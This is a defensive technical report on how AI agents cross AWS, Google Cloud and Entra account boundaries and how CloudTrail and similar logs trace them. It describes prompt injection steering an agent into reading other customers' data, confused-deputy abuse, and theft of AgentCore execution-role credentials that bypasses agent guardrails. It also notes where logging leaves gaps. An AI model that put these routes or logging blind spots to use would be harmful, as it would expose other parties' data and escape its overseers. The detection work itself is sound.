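# Cross-Account and Cross-Project Access by AI Agents in the Cloud, and How It Is Detected

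## Cloud accounts, agent identities and the ways access crosses between accounts

Cross-account access happens when an identity in one cloud account uses a resource, such as a database table or storage bucket, in another. The identity might represent a person, a scheduled program or an AI agent, which is a program in which a language model decides the next step and carries it out by calling tools and services. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google Cloud and Microsoft all let customers divide their systems into separate units, and a request from one unit to another fails unless someone has granted access. The unit is an account on AWS and a project on Google Cloud. Microsoft's nearest equivalent is the tenant, a customer's own instance of the identity service Entra. In this report, an account boundary is the line between two such units on any of these platforms.

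Agents often cross account and project boundaries because much of their usefulness comes from connecting systems that different teams run. A customer service agent, for example, has to look up orders, which are usually in another team's database. An intruder who takes control of the agent can use the same permission to read that database. The provider's logs record both uses in much the same way, so the work of detection is mostly to distinguish the intruder's activity from the agent's normal work.

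### What an account, a project and a tenant isolate

AWS (2025) advises businesses to spread their systems across many accounts, whether they are new to its cloud or already growing in it, mainly to contain damage. It calls the account the "foundational security boundary" of its cloud. If an application fails or an intruder gets in, the damage should stay within that account. Sensitive data benefits most, and AWS notes that keeping it in dedicated accounts can reduce the number of people and programs with access to it.

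Companies also use separate accounts for more mundane reasons. AWS reports costs by account and sets usage quotas by account, so a runaway program in one account cannot use up another's quota. A company that buys a competitor can take over its accounts intact. An auditor who asks about payment card data can look at a single account. A business that creates accounts for all these purposes ends up with many, and presumably with a good deal of legitimate traffic between them.

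A Google Cloud project does a similar job at a lower level. According to Google Cloud's *Using resource hierarchy for access control*, a project is a trust boundary inside a company, and services in the same project trust each other to some degree by default. Projects can be grouped into folders, and the organisation, which represents the company, sits above both. An identity's permissions on a resource are the sum of those granted on the resource itself and those inherited from higher levels. For example, an identity granted a role on a folder holds that role in every project in the folder, even if no rule in those projects grants it. A project team needs permission to view the parent's policy to see inherited grants, so it may not know everyone who can access its project. The organisation's administrators can view and manage all of its projects, according to Google Cloud's *About resource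 hierarchy*.

An Entra tenant is a stricter boundary. It holds the users, groups, devices and applications, generally of a single organisation, and Microsoft states that Entra by default refuses every operation by an identity from another tenant. Microsoft's *Data protection considerations* lists the two ways an administrator of the target tenant can allow access: creating a local representation of the outside identity, such as a guest account, or setting a policy that accepts identities from the other tenant.

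Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, further divides a customer's resources into subscriptions, containers for billing and management. According to Microsoft's *Azure resource management fundamentals*, each subscription uses exactly one Entra tenant to authenticate its users and services, but a tenant can serve many subscriptions. Anyone with a tenant's top administrative role, Global Administrator, always has access to everything in the tenant, so Microsoft tells customers to use separate tenants for environments that must not share administrators.

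Crossing between two Google projects in one organisation, or two Azure subscriptions in one tenant, is a smaller step than crossing between two tenants, because the same administrators control both sides and a single grant at a higher level can cover both. Between tenants, someone in the target tenant has to admit the foreign identity. AWS accounts arguably fall in between. A company can manage all its accounts together and restrict them centrally, but an ordinary identity in one account has no access to another until the second account grants it.

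### An agent in one account, a table in another

Suppose a retailer runs its customer service systems in an AWS account named "support" and keeps its sales records in an account named "data". An AI agent in the support account answers customers' questions, and to do so it has to read a table of orders in the data account. Support is the source account, where the agent's identity lives, and data is the target account, where the resource lives. (AWS's own terms are the trusted and the trusting account.)

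The agent makes its requests as a principal, an identity that can hold permissions and make requests. On AWS this principal is normally a role, a set of permissions that a program or person takes on temporarily. The role an agent's runtime uses to call AWS services is called its execution role. The support team attaches a permission policy to this role. The policy is a document that lists the actions the role may take and the resources it may take them on, and here it allows the role to read the order table.

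The data team also has to set up a trust relationship, a standing rule in the target account that lets named outside principals in. The simplest version is a rule on the table itself that names the agent's role. When the agent requests an order from the table, AWS evaluates the request under each account's rules and allows it only if both evaluations allow it, according to AWS's *Cross-account policy evaluation logic*. Both teams must therefore permit the access.

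The data team's rule can name either the agent's role or the whole support account. If it names the whole account, support's administrators decide which of their principals get access, up to the limit the data team has set. AWS's *Cross account resource access in IAM* (2025) explains that AWS checks permissions at the time of each request, so a principal whose own policy covers all resources everywhere gains access to anything another account later opens to its account. For example, if the support team gave the agent such a policy in the spring and the data team opens the order table to the whole support account in the autumn, the agent can read the table from then on, although nobody has edited its permissions.

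Alternatively, the data team can create a role in its own account, allow that role to read the table, and attach a trust policy that names the agent's role as one that may assume it. The agent's runtime then requests temporary credentials from AWS, which is called role assumption, and uses them to read the table until they expire after a fixed period. While using the data account's role, the agent gives up its own role's permissions, whereas with a direct grant on the table it keeps them and can copy data from one account to the other in a single session. The difference is smaller in practice because a program can hold both sets of credentials and switch between them.

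The provider keeps an audit log of which principal made which request on which resource. In CloudTrail, AWS's logging service, every record identifies the caller and, if the caller used temporary credentials, how it got them. AWS logs requests to a table in DynamoDB, its database service, in both accounts so that each side can track who read what, according to AWS's *Cross-account access with resource-based policies in DynamoDB*. However, AWS records calls that read or write a table's contents only for customers who have switched on data-level logging, which AWS charges for. If the data team has not switched it on, the agent can read every order in the table without leaving a record in the data account's CloudTrail log.

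Google Cloud's audit logs record every change to an access policy, so a defender can find out when someone opened a project to an outsider. Entra's audit logs cover changes to users, applications, roles and policies, and Microsoft also reports sign-ins.

### What sets an agent apart from other programs

An agent chooses its calls at run time, whereas a conventional program makes the calls its code prescribes. If a nightly job that has copied the same table for a year reads a different one, either somebody changed the code or something is wrong. But when two customers ask an agent about late deliveries in different words, it can make different sequences of calls, all of them legitimate. Administrators therefore cannot list in advance what an agent will need, which tempts them to grant it too much access, and defenders cannot treat every new call as suspicious.

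An agent sometimes acts for itself and sometimes for a user, and the provider has to distinguish the two. Under AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP02 Separate agent and human user permission*, an agent working alone uses only its own service identity, while an agent working for a user carries the user's identity as a claim in its token without taking over the user's credentials. Google Cloud makes the same distinction and says that when one of its agents acts for a user, the logs show both identities.

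Many organisations will not yet have given their agents separate identities. According to AWS, teams commonly run an agent on an employee's credentials, which makes it impossible to tell from the log whether the agent or the employee made a request. Others put several agents behind one shared account, so their requests can't be told apart. AWS recommends a separate role for each type of agent, with a recognisable name and a tag that marks it as an agent, and a company-wide rule that stops agents from assuming roles meant for people. The tag is of limited help because it appears mainly in records of management calls, and AWS advises investigators to search by role name first.

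Google Cloud gives each agent its own principal, derived from the resource that hosts it. If a team deletes an agent and deploys a replacement, the replacement gets a new principal even if its display name, code and configuration are the same. An unfamiliar identity in the log may therefore be just a redeployed agent. The old agent's grants stay in the policies, inactive, until someone removes them.

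The most important property of an agent for security is that text can steer it. A language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as one stream of text, so a sentence planted in a complaint, a web page or a database field can work as an instruction. Security researchers call this prompt injection. Suppose a message to the retailer's support agent contains hidden directions to look up other customers' orders. If the agent follows them, it sends the requests from its usual runtime under its usual role, and AWS will allow every request if that role can read the whole table. The attacker has not stolen a credential or broken any rule that AWS enforces. CloudTrail records the principal and the request, but not the text that led the agent to make it.

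### Five ways across an account boundary

Access can cross from one account to another in at least five ways, and the identity named in the target account's log depends on which one was used. This matters because the target's defenders often can't see the source account's log and have to start from their own.

With a direct grant, the rule on the resource names an outside principal, and the target's log only partly identifies the caller. CloudTrail records it as another AWS account. For storage buckets, according to an answer on AWS's question-and-answer forum, re:Post, in the thread *Discrepancy between CloudTrail and S3 access logs for GetObject events*, the bucket owner's CloudTrail log includes the outside account's number but leaves the principal's readable name empty, though the bucket's separate access logs contain it. AWS's service for shared data lakes behaves similarly. According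 to AWS's *Cross-account CloudTrail logging* (2026), the owner's log by default includes the account number and an opaque identifier for the principal, and the readable name appears only if the source account opts in. The data team in the example could then see that a principal in the support account had read its records and that the same principal returned the next day, but it would have to ask that account's owner which agent it was.

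When the agent assumes the data account's role, the data account's log records the event and attributes it to the support account by account number. Until 2016, AWS wrote this record only to the log of the account that assumed the role. AWS's *CloudTrail userIdentity element* shows that each request made with the role is logged under the data account's own role, with a session name the caller supplied. A single read, viewed alone, therefore looks like internal access. Google Cloud's counterpart is service account impersonation, in which one principal obtains short-lived credentials for a service account, an identity meant for programs. The log then names the service account as the caller. Impersonation is not available with Google's dedicated agent identities, so agents that use this route do so through ordinary service accounts.

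Cloud services often need to act inside a customer's account, for example to start a machine or fetch a file, and they do so under principals that the provider creates and manages. Google Cloud calls these service agents. When an AWS service assumes a role the customer owns, CloudTrail records the caller's type as an AWS service. The log therefore names the service, even if someone's AI agent started the request. For requests made in the scope of certain services, AWS can add the resource behind the call and the account that owns it to the record, but those fields are optional.

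An Entra application can have identities in several tenants at once. Its definition, the application object, is stored in its home tenant, where its developers registered it. Each other tenant that admits the application gets a service principal, a local instance with its own permissions. When the application reads something in the target tenant, it acts as the local service principal, and the target's log records that service principal's name. The application's identifier is the same in every tenant, so it links each service principal to the application object. Blueprints, the Entra objects from which organisations create agent identities, can span tenants in the same way.

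An intruder who steals an agent's credentials can reach other accounts without any new grant of access. The intruder copies the agent's keys or token out of its runtime and uses them from another machine to reach whatever the agent could reach, including accounts that trust it. The target's log shows the same name it would show for the agent. The network address and client software may differ, and CloudTrail records both, but neither is conclusive, because a runtime's address can change for innocent reasons and the caller declares its own client software. Google Cloud tries to prevent this use of stolen tokens with token binding, which ties an agent's access token to a certificate belonging to that agent. Google states that a bound token does not work outside the agent's trusted runtime. Even if that is always true, token binding does not protect against prompt injection, where the requests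 come from the right runtime.

### Lateral movement and ATT&CK

Lateral movement is when an intruder moves from the first system or account they breached to others. Someone who breaks into the retailer's support account and then reads the order table in the data account has moved laterally. In an office network, intruders typically move from machine to machine, but in the cloud they often reach the target account without using any machine in it, by sending a request with a credential the account accepts.

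Legitimate cross-account access and lateral movement can consist of the same requests. Companies routinely use direct grants, assumed roles, provider-managed identities and multi-tenant applications for their intended purposes. Their use becomes lateral movement when an intruder controls the principal, which audit logs don't record. A defender has to infer it from circumstances such as a principal accessing an account for the first time, a credential being used from an unfamiliar place, or a burst of reads with no related customer enquiry.

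Defenders use ATT&CK as a common vocabulary for intruder behaviour. It is a public catalogue that MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains from reported attacks. It groups behaviour by tactic, which is what the intruder is trying to achieve at that stage, and within each tactic by technique, which is how the intruder tries to achieve it. Lateral movement is one of the tactics. Every technique has an identifier, which security teams attach to their detection rules so that they can see which techniques they cover and compare notes with others. A match between a log entry and a technique is weaker evidence of an intrusion than the label may suggest. It means that intruders have been known to behave this way, but administrators and their agents also use the same techniques for access between accounts.

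## An AWS agent that assumes a role in another account

The retailer's data team can give the support agent access through a rule on the order table or a role in the team's own account. A company with many systems will probably need roles for some of them because, as AWS notes, not all of its services accept rules on individual resources. Roles make an agent harder to trace, since an investigator has to match records from both accounts to find out which agent read the data.

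### From the first permission to the later calls

The support team first adds a permission to the agent's execution role. The permission allows only the AssumeRole action, and only on the OrderReader role in the data account. Without this permission, the agent cannot assume OrderReader even if the data team allows it to.

The data team gives OrderReader a permission policy that lets it read the order table and a trust policy that names the agent's execution role. The trust policy can also set conditions, such as a session name the caller must use. AWS classes the trust policy as a resource-based policy, which makes sense if we treat the role as the resource the agent is asking to use.

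When the agent needs to look up an order, its runtime sends an AssumeRole call to the Security Token Service (STS), which issues AWS's temporary credentials. The call contains OrderReader's full name and a session name that the caller chooses. If the policies in both accounts allow the call, STS returns an access key ID, a secret key, a session token and an expiry time. The runtime signs its next requests with these credentials until they expire.

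The runtime can also send a session policy with the call, which can only narrow what the session may do. If OrderReader could write to the table as well as read it, the runtime could ask for a read-only session before each lookup. AWS recommends a session policy for every tool an agent uses, because otherwise the execution role's permissions apply to everything the agent does. The advice seems sound as long as ordinary code picks the policy, since a planted instruction can presumably make a language model pick a wider one.

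### The external ID and the confused deputy

OrderReader trusts one role in an account that the same company owns. Trust is harder to manage when the agent belongs to a supplier with many customers. Suppose the retailer hires a firm whose agent looks for savings in cloud bills, and the firm serves hundreds of companies from a single AWS account. Each customer creates a role that trusts the firm's account and gives the firm the role's name. The firm's software stores the name and assumes the role whenever that customer asks for a report.

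Role names are not secret, so another customer could learn or guess the name of the retailer's role and enter it in the firm's settings as its own. When that customer asks for a report, the firm's software assumes the retailer's role and gives the customer the retailer's data. AWS allows the request because it comes from the account the retailer trusts. AWS's *The confused deputy problem* uses this case to explain the term. The firm is the deputy, and someone with fewer permissions has tricked it into using its permissions for them.

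The remedy is an external ID, a value the firm generates for each customer. Say the retailer's is 12345 and the other customer's is 67890. The retailer adds a condition to its trust policy requiring the caller to present 12345. The firm's software always sends the ID of the customer it is working for, so when the other customer asks for a report using the retailer's role, the software sends 67890 and the call fails.

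AWS states that anyone with permission to view a role can read its external ID, so the ID is not a password. It works because the firm assigns it and customers cannot change it. If customers could choose their own IDs, one could choose the retailer's. AWS also tells suppliers to try assuming each new role without the ID, and to store the role only if that attempt fails. FireMon's *Advanced Techniques for Defending AWS ExternalID and Cross-Account AssumeRole Access* cites a survey by the security firm Praetorian, which found that 37% of 90 suppliers had not implemented the external ID correctly. The survey is several years old, so the share today may be quite different.

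With an AI agent, the supplier's code should take the external ID from the customer's login rather than let the model choose it, because a customer might persuade the agent to use another customer's ID. Even a correct external ID doesn't prevent prompt injection within one customer's work. If an attacker plants instructions in the retailer's own billing data and the agent follows them while preparing the retailer's report, the agent's call carries the retailer's ID and AWS allows it.

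AWS's own services can be confused deputies too. If a storage bucket accepts log files from CloudTrail without further conditions, a stranger who knows the bucket's name can configure CloudTrail in another account to send files there. AWS services therefore include in their requests the account and resource they are acting for, and the bucket's owner can write a rule that checks them.

### What CloudTrail records in each account

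A successful role assumption across accounts produces two CloudTrail records, one for each account. Three fields matter most for tracing the agent:

- **userIdentity** describes who made the request.
- **recipientAccountId** is the number of the account that received this copy of the record.
- **sharedEventID** is a value that both copies have in common, although each also has its own event ID.

AWS's *CloudTrail record contents for management, data, and network activity events* adds that CloudTrail includes sharedEventID only when it delivers records of one action to more than one account. A role assumption within a single account lacks this field, so checking for it is a quick way to identify cross-account role assumptions.

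Here is an invented example, cut down to the fields that matter. The support account is 111111111111 and the data account is 222222222222. This is the data account's copy:

```
eventTime             2026-09-14T09:12:03Z
eventName             AssumeRole
userIdentity
  type                AWSAccount
  accountId           111111111111
  principalId         AROAEXAMPLESUPPORT:run-4471
requestParameters
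  roleArn             arn:aws:iam::222222222222:role/OrderReader
  roleSessionName     order-lookup
responseElements
  accessKeyId         ASIAEXAMPLE7Q2
recipientAccountId    222222222222
sharedEventID         5d1c-EXAMPLE
```

And this is the support account's copy of the same event:

```
eventTime             2026-09-14T09:12:03Z
eventName             AssumeRole
userIdentity
  type                AssumedRole
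  accountId           111111111111
  principalId         AROAEXAMPLESUPPORT:run-4471
  sessionIssuer.arn   arn:aws:iam::111111111111:role/agent-role-orders
requestParameters
  roleArn             arn:aws:iam::222222222222:role/OrderReader
  roleSessionName     order-lookup
responseElements
  accessKeyId         ASIAEXAMPLE7Q2
recipientAccountId    111111111111
sharedEventID         5d1c-EXAMPLE
```

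The data account's copy gives the caller's account number and an opaque ID for the caller, followed by the name of the session the caller was already in. Only the support account's copy includes the role's readable name.

Suppose the data team finds an odd read of the order table at 09:14. Its record identifies the caller as an assumed role, OrderReader, in account 222222222222, with the session name "order-lookup" and the access key ID ASIAEXAMPLE7Q2. It doesn't include the support account's number. To find the origin, the data team searches its own log for the AssumeRole record that issued ASIAEXAMPLE7Q2, which is the first record above. That record contains the support account's number and the sharedEventID 5d1c-EXAMPLE. Someone with access to the support account's log then searches for the same sharedEventID and finds the second record, which identifies agent-role-orders and its session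 run-4471.

AWS describes the same steps for a deleted storage bucket. The join also works in reverse, because every call signed with ASIAEXAMPLE7Q2 belongs to the same session. But if the agent belongs to another company, the data team has to ask that company to do the last step.

An investigator can link an AssumeRole call to later calls made with the same credentials by searching for the access key ID in the AssumeRole response. CloudTrail normally omits responses from its records of read-only calls, and it classes AssumeRole as read-only, but according to AWS it records the whole AssumeRole response except the secret key. AWS warns that the access key ID may be missing or empty in the record of a later call for security reasons. In that case, the investigator can use the role, the session name and the time AWS issued the credentials, which CloudTrail repeats in the later records.

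AWS's documentation is inconsistent on recipientAccountId. A sample in its guide to logging STS calls shows the target's account number in that field in the caller's copy, which contradicts both the field's definition and the bucket walk-through. This is most likely an editing slip, since the sample also gives two different expiry years for the same credentials. Anyone building a filter on the field should still check it against real records first.

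Failed attempts are a more serious gap, because AWS states that it does not log a denied cross-account role assumption in the target account. An intruder who has taken over the support agent could try twenty role names in the data account and fail each time without the data team seeing any sign of it. The attempts should be in the support account's log, because CloudTrail records all authenticated requests to STS, but the support team would have to look for them.

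### How a direct grant looks different

If the data team had granted access through a rule on the table instead, the agent would have kept its own identity, and the record in the data account would show 111111111111 as the caller's account. In AWS's example, one account uses an encryption key that another account owns, and each gets a copy of the record. The caller's account number matches recipientAccountId in the calling account's copy but not in the key owner's.

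An analyst can therefore find direct use by listing the records where the two numbers differ. The same search finds the AssumeRole record that starts a session in the data account, but it misses everything done in that session, including the read at 09:14, because both numbers are then 222222222222.

CloudTrail doesn't show the owner of a storage bucket a readable name for an outside caller. An answer on AWS re:Post suggests making outsiders assume a role in the owner's account first, so that the owner's log would show a full name for every call. But that name consists of the owner's role and a session name that the caller chose, so the owner still needs the join to identify the caller.

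### Role chaining and what survives it

An agent can use the credentials of one assumed role to assume another, which AWS calls role chaining. Suppose OrderReader is allowed to assume a role named InvoiceReader in a third account, "finance". When the agent does so, the finance account's log shows the caller as an identity in the data account and doesn't show the support account, where the agent runs. To trace the request to the agent, the finance team would have to ask the data team which session was behind it, and the data team would have to ask the support team. Each link in the chain requires joining another account's log.

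Some labels make this easier, though not all of them pass from one role to the next.

| Label | Passes to the next role in a chain | Where CloudTrail shows it |
|---|---|---|
| Session name | No, each session gets a new one | The AssumeRole record and each later call |
| Source identity | Yes, and nobody can change it | The AssumeRole record and each later call |
| Session tag | Only if the caller marks it transitive | Mainly the AssumeRole record |
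| Tag on the role itself | No | Enriched records, if the customer has set them up |

Source identity is the most useful for tracing. It is a string of 2 to 64 characters that the caller sets when it assumes a role. AWS's *Monitor and control actions taken with assumed roles* states that the value stays fixed throughout the chain. If the agent's runtime sets it to "agent-orders" when it assumes OrderReader, the finance team will find "agent-orders" in every logged call made under InvoiceReader, without needing anyone else's log.

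The caller's permission policy and the target role's trust policy must both allow the source identity to be set at each link in the chain, or the role assumption fails. AWS does not control what the string contains, so the data team should write its trust policy to accept only "agent-orders" from the agent's execution role. An intruder who takes over the runtime then has to supply the same string, so the label still correctly identifies the agent whose role began the chain but does not show that the agent was behaving normally. CloudTrail does not capture source identity when an AWS service acts on behalf of an employee or another externally authenticated user.

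Session tags are key-value pairs, such as "Department: Engineering", that the caller passes with the AssumeRole call, up to 50 at a time. According to AWS, STS drops them at the next role unless the caller has marked them as transitive, which keeps them for the rest of the chain. CloudTrail lists the inherited tags separately in the next AssumeRole record. A tag attached to the role itself can't be transitive, so a caller who wants to pass it on has to send it again as a session tag.

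A tag that the agent's own code sets is only as reliable as that code. AWS's *Propagate user authorization context in AI agents with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes a stronger arrangement. Sales and finance staff use the same agent, and each employee's department comes from a signed login token. The agent passes the token to STS, which checks the signature and copies the department into a session tag. A policy then allows the session to read only the rows for that department. The agent's own role has no access to the table, so an attacker who steers the agent with planted text can read only what the current user could.

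Session tags also require the TagSession permission in the role's trust policy. AWS's guide to session tags says role assumption fails without it, but the post about login tokens says STS silently drops the tags and AWS refuses the later data requests. The second outcome would be harder to diagnose, and in a system that uses tags only to label sessions, the missing tags might go unnoticed.

### Marking a session as an agent's

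Labels help only if the agent has its own identity. AWS recommends giving each type of agent a separate role, naming it agent-role-<agent-name>, and tagging it with "PrincipalType: Agent" and the agent's name. If one agent assumes another's role before calling it, AWS recommends including the first agent's identifier in the session name, so that the log shows which agent called which.

The tag is more useful for controlling access than for investigating it. AWS can read the role's tags when it decides whether to allow a request, so the company-wide rule that keeps agents out of human operators' roles can rely on them. But CloudTrail shows tags mainly for calls made with session tags, so a tag that exists only on the role may never appear in the log.

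CloudTrail can partly fix this by adding the tags of principals and resources to its records, but only if the customer stores them in an event data store, CloudTrail's searchable log database, and configures the store to include tags. Ordinary trails, the standard way to deliver logs to a storage bucket, never include these tags, and neither does the event history in the console. A detection system that reads from a trail therefore has to rely on role names.

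AWS's documents use different tags for agents. The guidance on agents and people uses "PrincipalType: Agent", while the security post on agent access uses "Usage: Agent" for roles and "AccessType: AI" for sessions. A company should pick one of these and keep to it, because a search for one will not find the others.

The naming pattern is less useful across accounts because the data team sees AROAEXAMPLESUPPORT in its AssumeRole record, not agent-role-orders. If each agent type has its own role, the support team can give the data team a list of which ID belongs to which agent, and the data team can then recognise each agent's sessions in its own log. If several agents share a role, the data team can't use such a list to tell them apart.

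### Context keys from MCP servers

Many agents reach AWS through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting language models to tools. An MCP server offers the agent tools and turns the agent's tool calls into requests to AWS. AWS runs some of these servers, and those add two context keys, which are facts about a request that a policy can test. The key aws:ViaAWSMCPService is true for any request that comes through one of AWS's servers, and aws:CalledViaAWSMCP contains the name of the server.

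The keys let an administrator treat a person and an agent differently even if both use the same role. AWS's example is a policy that allows reading from storage but denies deletion when the request comes through one of its MCP servers. AWS adds the keys inside its own service, so the caller can't forge them.

CloudTrail also records the MCP server's name in its entry for the resulting call, in the fields for the invoking service, the network address and the client software. If the support agent used OrderReader through one of AWS's servers, the data team should therefore be able to see from its own log that the reads came through MCP, without joining it to another log. The team needs data-level logging switched on, because AWS classes these calls as data events. It also loses the original network address, which might have shown that the request came from an unusual place, because the server's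 name replaces it.

A server that the customer runs gets no such keys, and nothing in its requests distinguishes an agent from any other program with valid credentials. The customer has to change the server's code so that it assumes a role with a session tag such as "AccessType: AI", and then write policies that test the tag. Anyone who can change the server's code can also change or omit the tag.

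AWS's post on agent access shows these tags in the AssumeRole record under a field named principalTags, but the sample AssumeRole record in AWS's logging guide has them under one named tags, so a query should probably check both. The post also suggests using the session name to link a tagged session to its later calls, but its sample code gives every session the same name. An access key ID would tell those sessions apart.

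Both methods fail if the agent doesn't use an MCP server. A coding assistant with a command line can call AWS directly with its user's credentials, and the request carries neither the context keys nor the session tag. AWS acknowledges this and advises customers to restrict the underlying role and consider removing general-purpose tools, such as the command line, from agents that don't need them.

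### A query for agent sessions in other accounts

The query below lists every session that an agent role in one account starts in another. It begins with the source accounts' logs, because only their copies of the AssumeRole record contain role names, and then follows each session into the target account. It works only if the company uses AWS's naming pattern and collects its accounts' logs in one place. AWS's *Receiving CloudTrail log files from multiple accounts* explains how to have CloudTrail deliver the logs to a single bucket.

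```
In the source accounts' logs, take each AssumeRole record where
    the caller is an assumed role
    the name of the caller's role begins with "agent-role-"
    the account number in roleArn differs from the caller's account number
    there is no error code

For each record, list
    the agent's role and session name
    the target account and the role assumed there
    the time, the network address and the source identity, if set
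    the access key ID that STS issued

In the target account's log, find
    the AssumeRole record with the same sharedEventID
    every later record with that access key ID
```

Elastic, which makes security software, provides a ready-made rule called *AWS STS Role Chaining*. The rule raises an alert the first time one role assumes another, and it identifies the caller from the same field this query uses. The target account's copy of the record lacks that field, so a rule like this cannot identify an outside caller from that account's log alone.

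The query misses access through direct grants, which involves no AssumeRole call. For storage buckets, a second search of the source account's log, this time for the agent's role name, can find some of this access. AWS's *Amazon S3 CloudTrail events* states that CloudTrail delivers records of calls on individual objects to the account that made the calls, except for some denied requests.

It also misses agents that run on an employee's credentials or under a role with some other name. Even if its role follows the naming pattern, the agent that exchanges a user's login token for credentials is missed too, because it uses a different STS call, AssumeRoleWithWebIdentity. For that call, CloudTrail records the user's identity as the caller and writes nothing to a calling account's log. If the data team set up a role for this call in its own account, that account's log would show that a named user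 had started a session but would not show the agent's role.

The query finds only the first crossing in a chain of roles. OrderReader does not begin with "agent-role-", so the step from the data account to finance doesn't match. An analyst can extend the search by looking in the data account's log for AssumeRole calls signed with the access key ID from the first step, and repeating this until no more are found. A source identity would remove the need to repeat the search, provided every account in the chain allows it.

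The results leave out failed attempts only because the query excludes records with an error code. Removing that filter adds the failed attempts recorded in the source accounts' logs. The list of later calls can be incomplete for reasons that changing the query can't fix, such as an empty access key ID or a target account without data-level logging.

An intruder who assumes OrderReader with the agent's stolen credentials also appears in the list as agent-role-orders. Most entries will be legitimate role assumptions, so the list is most useful as an inventory of the accounts the agents access.

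## Amazon Bedrock AgentCore: agents called from other accounts and execution roles used elsewhere

If the retailer runs its support agent on Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, AWS's managed platform for agents, access can cross an account boundary in two more ways. Other accounts can call the agent, and an intruder who gets into the agent's runtime can take the execution role's credentials and use them elsewhere.

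AgentCore Runtime hosts an agent's code and runs each session in its own microVM, a small virtual machine isolated from the others. Other parts of the platform store the agent's memory, run code it writes, run a web browser for it and connect it to tools through a gateway.

### The workload identity and the execution role

An agent on AgentCore has a workload identity and an execution role. According to AWS's *IAM Permissions for AgentCore Runtime*, the role's trust policy lets only the AgentCore service assume the role, and only for resources in the customer's own account, so another account can't assume it.

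The workload identity identifies the agent to AgentCore's identity service, which issues access tokens for the agent. When a signed-in user calls the agent, the service issues a token tied to both the user and the agent, and AgentCore can then obtain access to an outside service on that user's behalf. In an example from AWS, the agent gets a Salesforce token that gives access only to the records the user may see. The workload identity doesn't sign calls to AWS databases or storage, so CloudTrail shows the execution role for those calls.

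AWS's sample policy for an execution role includes permission to request a token for any user ID, without proof that the user has signed in. AWS advises denying this permission in production systems that can use signed login tokens instead. If the role keeps the permission, an intruder in the runtime could presumably get tokens in other users' names.

### A shared agent called from a customer's account

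AWS's *Secure multi-tenant AI agents with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore resource-based policies* describes a software firm that runs one customer service agent in its own account for several client companies. One client is a large retailer whose developers call the agent from the retailer's account. Three policies must all allow the call:

- The policy on the runtime, in the firm's account, must allow the retailer's role.
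- The policy on the endpoint, also in the firm's account, must allow the same role. An endpoint is an address that leads to one version of the agent, and the default endpoint leads to the latest.
- The policy on the calling role, in the retailer's account, must allow the call on both the runtime and the endpoint.

The call fails if the firm writes a policy for the runtime but not for the endpoint. It also fails if the firm writes both policies but the retailer doesn't give its own role permission to make the call. A table in AWS's *Security in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* shows that a resource policy alone is enough to allow a call, but that can only be true within one account, because the same guide requires explicit permission on both the runtime and the endpoint for a caller from another account.

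The firm can also restrict where a client calls from. The second client in AWS's example is a healthcare company that may use the agent only from its private network. The firm adds a rule that denies requests from the company's role if they come from anywhere else, and this denial overrides every other permission. A thief who used the role's credentials from outside that network could not call the agent.

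Without resource policies, each client would typically have to assume a role in the firm's account before calling the agent. Granting access directly through a resource policy is simpler to run, but a query for AssumeRole records won't find these calls.

AWS classifies a call to an agent as a data event, which CloudTrail records only if the customer has turned on logging for that type of resource. If the firm has done so, its account should receive a record that identifies the retailer by account number and an opaque ID, as with other direct grants. The retailer may also receive a copy. The sample records in AWS's *Understanding Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Gateway CloudTrail events* include sharedEventID, the field that links copies in different accounts, but they show calls to a gateway rather than a runtime. A firm that depends on these records should make a test call from a second account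 and check the logs in both.

If an agent accepts login tokens instead of AWS-signed requests, its resource policy has to name everyone as a permitted principal. AgentCore checks the token before it evaluates the policy. Conditions on the caller's account or organisation have no effect for these agents, but conditions on the network still work. A search for policies open to everyone will therefore return agents that require a login.

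In AWS's gateway samples, the caller's account number for such a call is "anonymous", and a successful call has the user's token details in a separate field. Searching for cross-account access by comparing the caller's account number with recipientAccountId would therefore flag all of these calls.

#### Why later calls show the agent's role

The retailer's credentials sign only the call to the agent. AgentCore then runs the agent's code with the execution role's credentials, which the code uses for whatever it does next. If a question from the retailer makes the agent read a table of product details in the firm's account, the record of that read shows the firm's execution role. A question from the healthcare company would produce the same record with a different time. To find out which client prompted a read, the firm has to match times or check the agent's own logs.

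If the agent uses a tool through AgentCore's gateway, the log can contain a third role, because each gateway has its own role. AWS states that the gateway passes on information about the user but never signs in as the user. An investigator may still be able to identify the user from the gateway's record. AWS's sample record of a successful tool call includes the user's token details and a list of downstream request IDs, which the investigator could presumably match with the request ID in the database's record.

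AWS's *Understanding Credentials Management in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* recommends that an execution role have no more privileges than the people who can call the agent. A shared agent can hardly meet that standard with one role, because it has to reach every client's data and each client is entitled only to its own. The firm would need to give the agent narrower credentials for each request, for example by using session tags to limit access to one client's rows.

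The firm also has to be careful about which actions it grants, because AgentCore's resource policies can allow a caller to invoke the agent and also to run shell commands inside an active session. A client that can run these commands could read the execution role's credentials and use them from its own machines.

### How execution role credentials leave the runtime

AgentCore delivers the execution role's temporary credentials through a metadata service inside the microVM. AWS's guidance warns that any code or actor running there can read them. *AWS AgentCore Privilege Escalation*, by BeyondTrust, which sells access security software, examines who can gain that access and what evidence they leave.

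For the simplest method, an attacker needs an AWS identity with one permission, InvokeAgentRuntimeCommand, and the identifier of a runtime that accepts AWS-signed requests. A runtime that requires login tokens rejects the call. The attacker's command runs alongside the agent with full administrative rights and can retrieve the execution role's credentials. The request never goes through the model, so the agent's guardrails don't apply.

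An attacker who can create AgentCore resources and pass roles to AWS services can create a new runtime with a more powerful role attached and take that role's credentials. BeyondTrust found equivalent methods for AgentCore's code interpreter and custom browser, but customers can create both without a role, in which case there are no role credentials to take.

These methods exploit broad permissions rather than a bug. AWS's ready-made policy for full access to AgentCore includes permission to run commands directly, so an employee may have that permission without anyone having considered what it allows. AWS recommends withholding it from anyone who doesn't need it. BeyondTrust suggests denying it across the company, with a list of approved exceptions.

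CloudTrail by default records only the creation of these resources, not their use. Switching on data events adds the caller, time, network address and target of each call, but still leaves out the command. According to BeyondTrust, a defender has to look elsewhere for what the attacker submitted:

| Where the code runs | What records the commands or code |
|---|---|
| Runtime, or a harness (a runtime with a ready-made agent) | A log group in CloudWatch, AWS's monitoring service, which AWS creates automatically |
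| Code interpreter | Application logs, if the customer has set up their delivery |
| Custom browser | No AWS log, because the browser's usage logs contain only session details |

#### One agent taking over another

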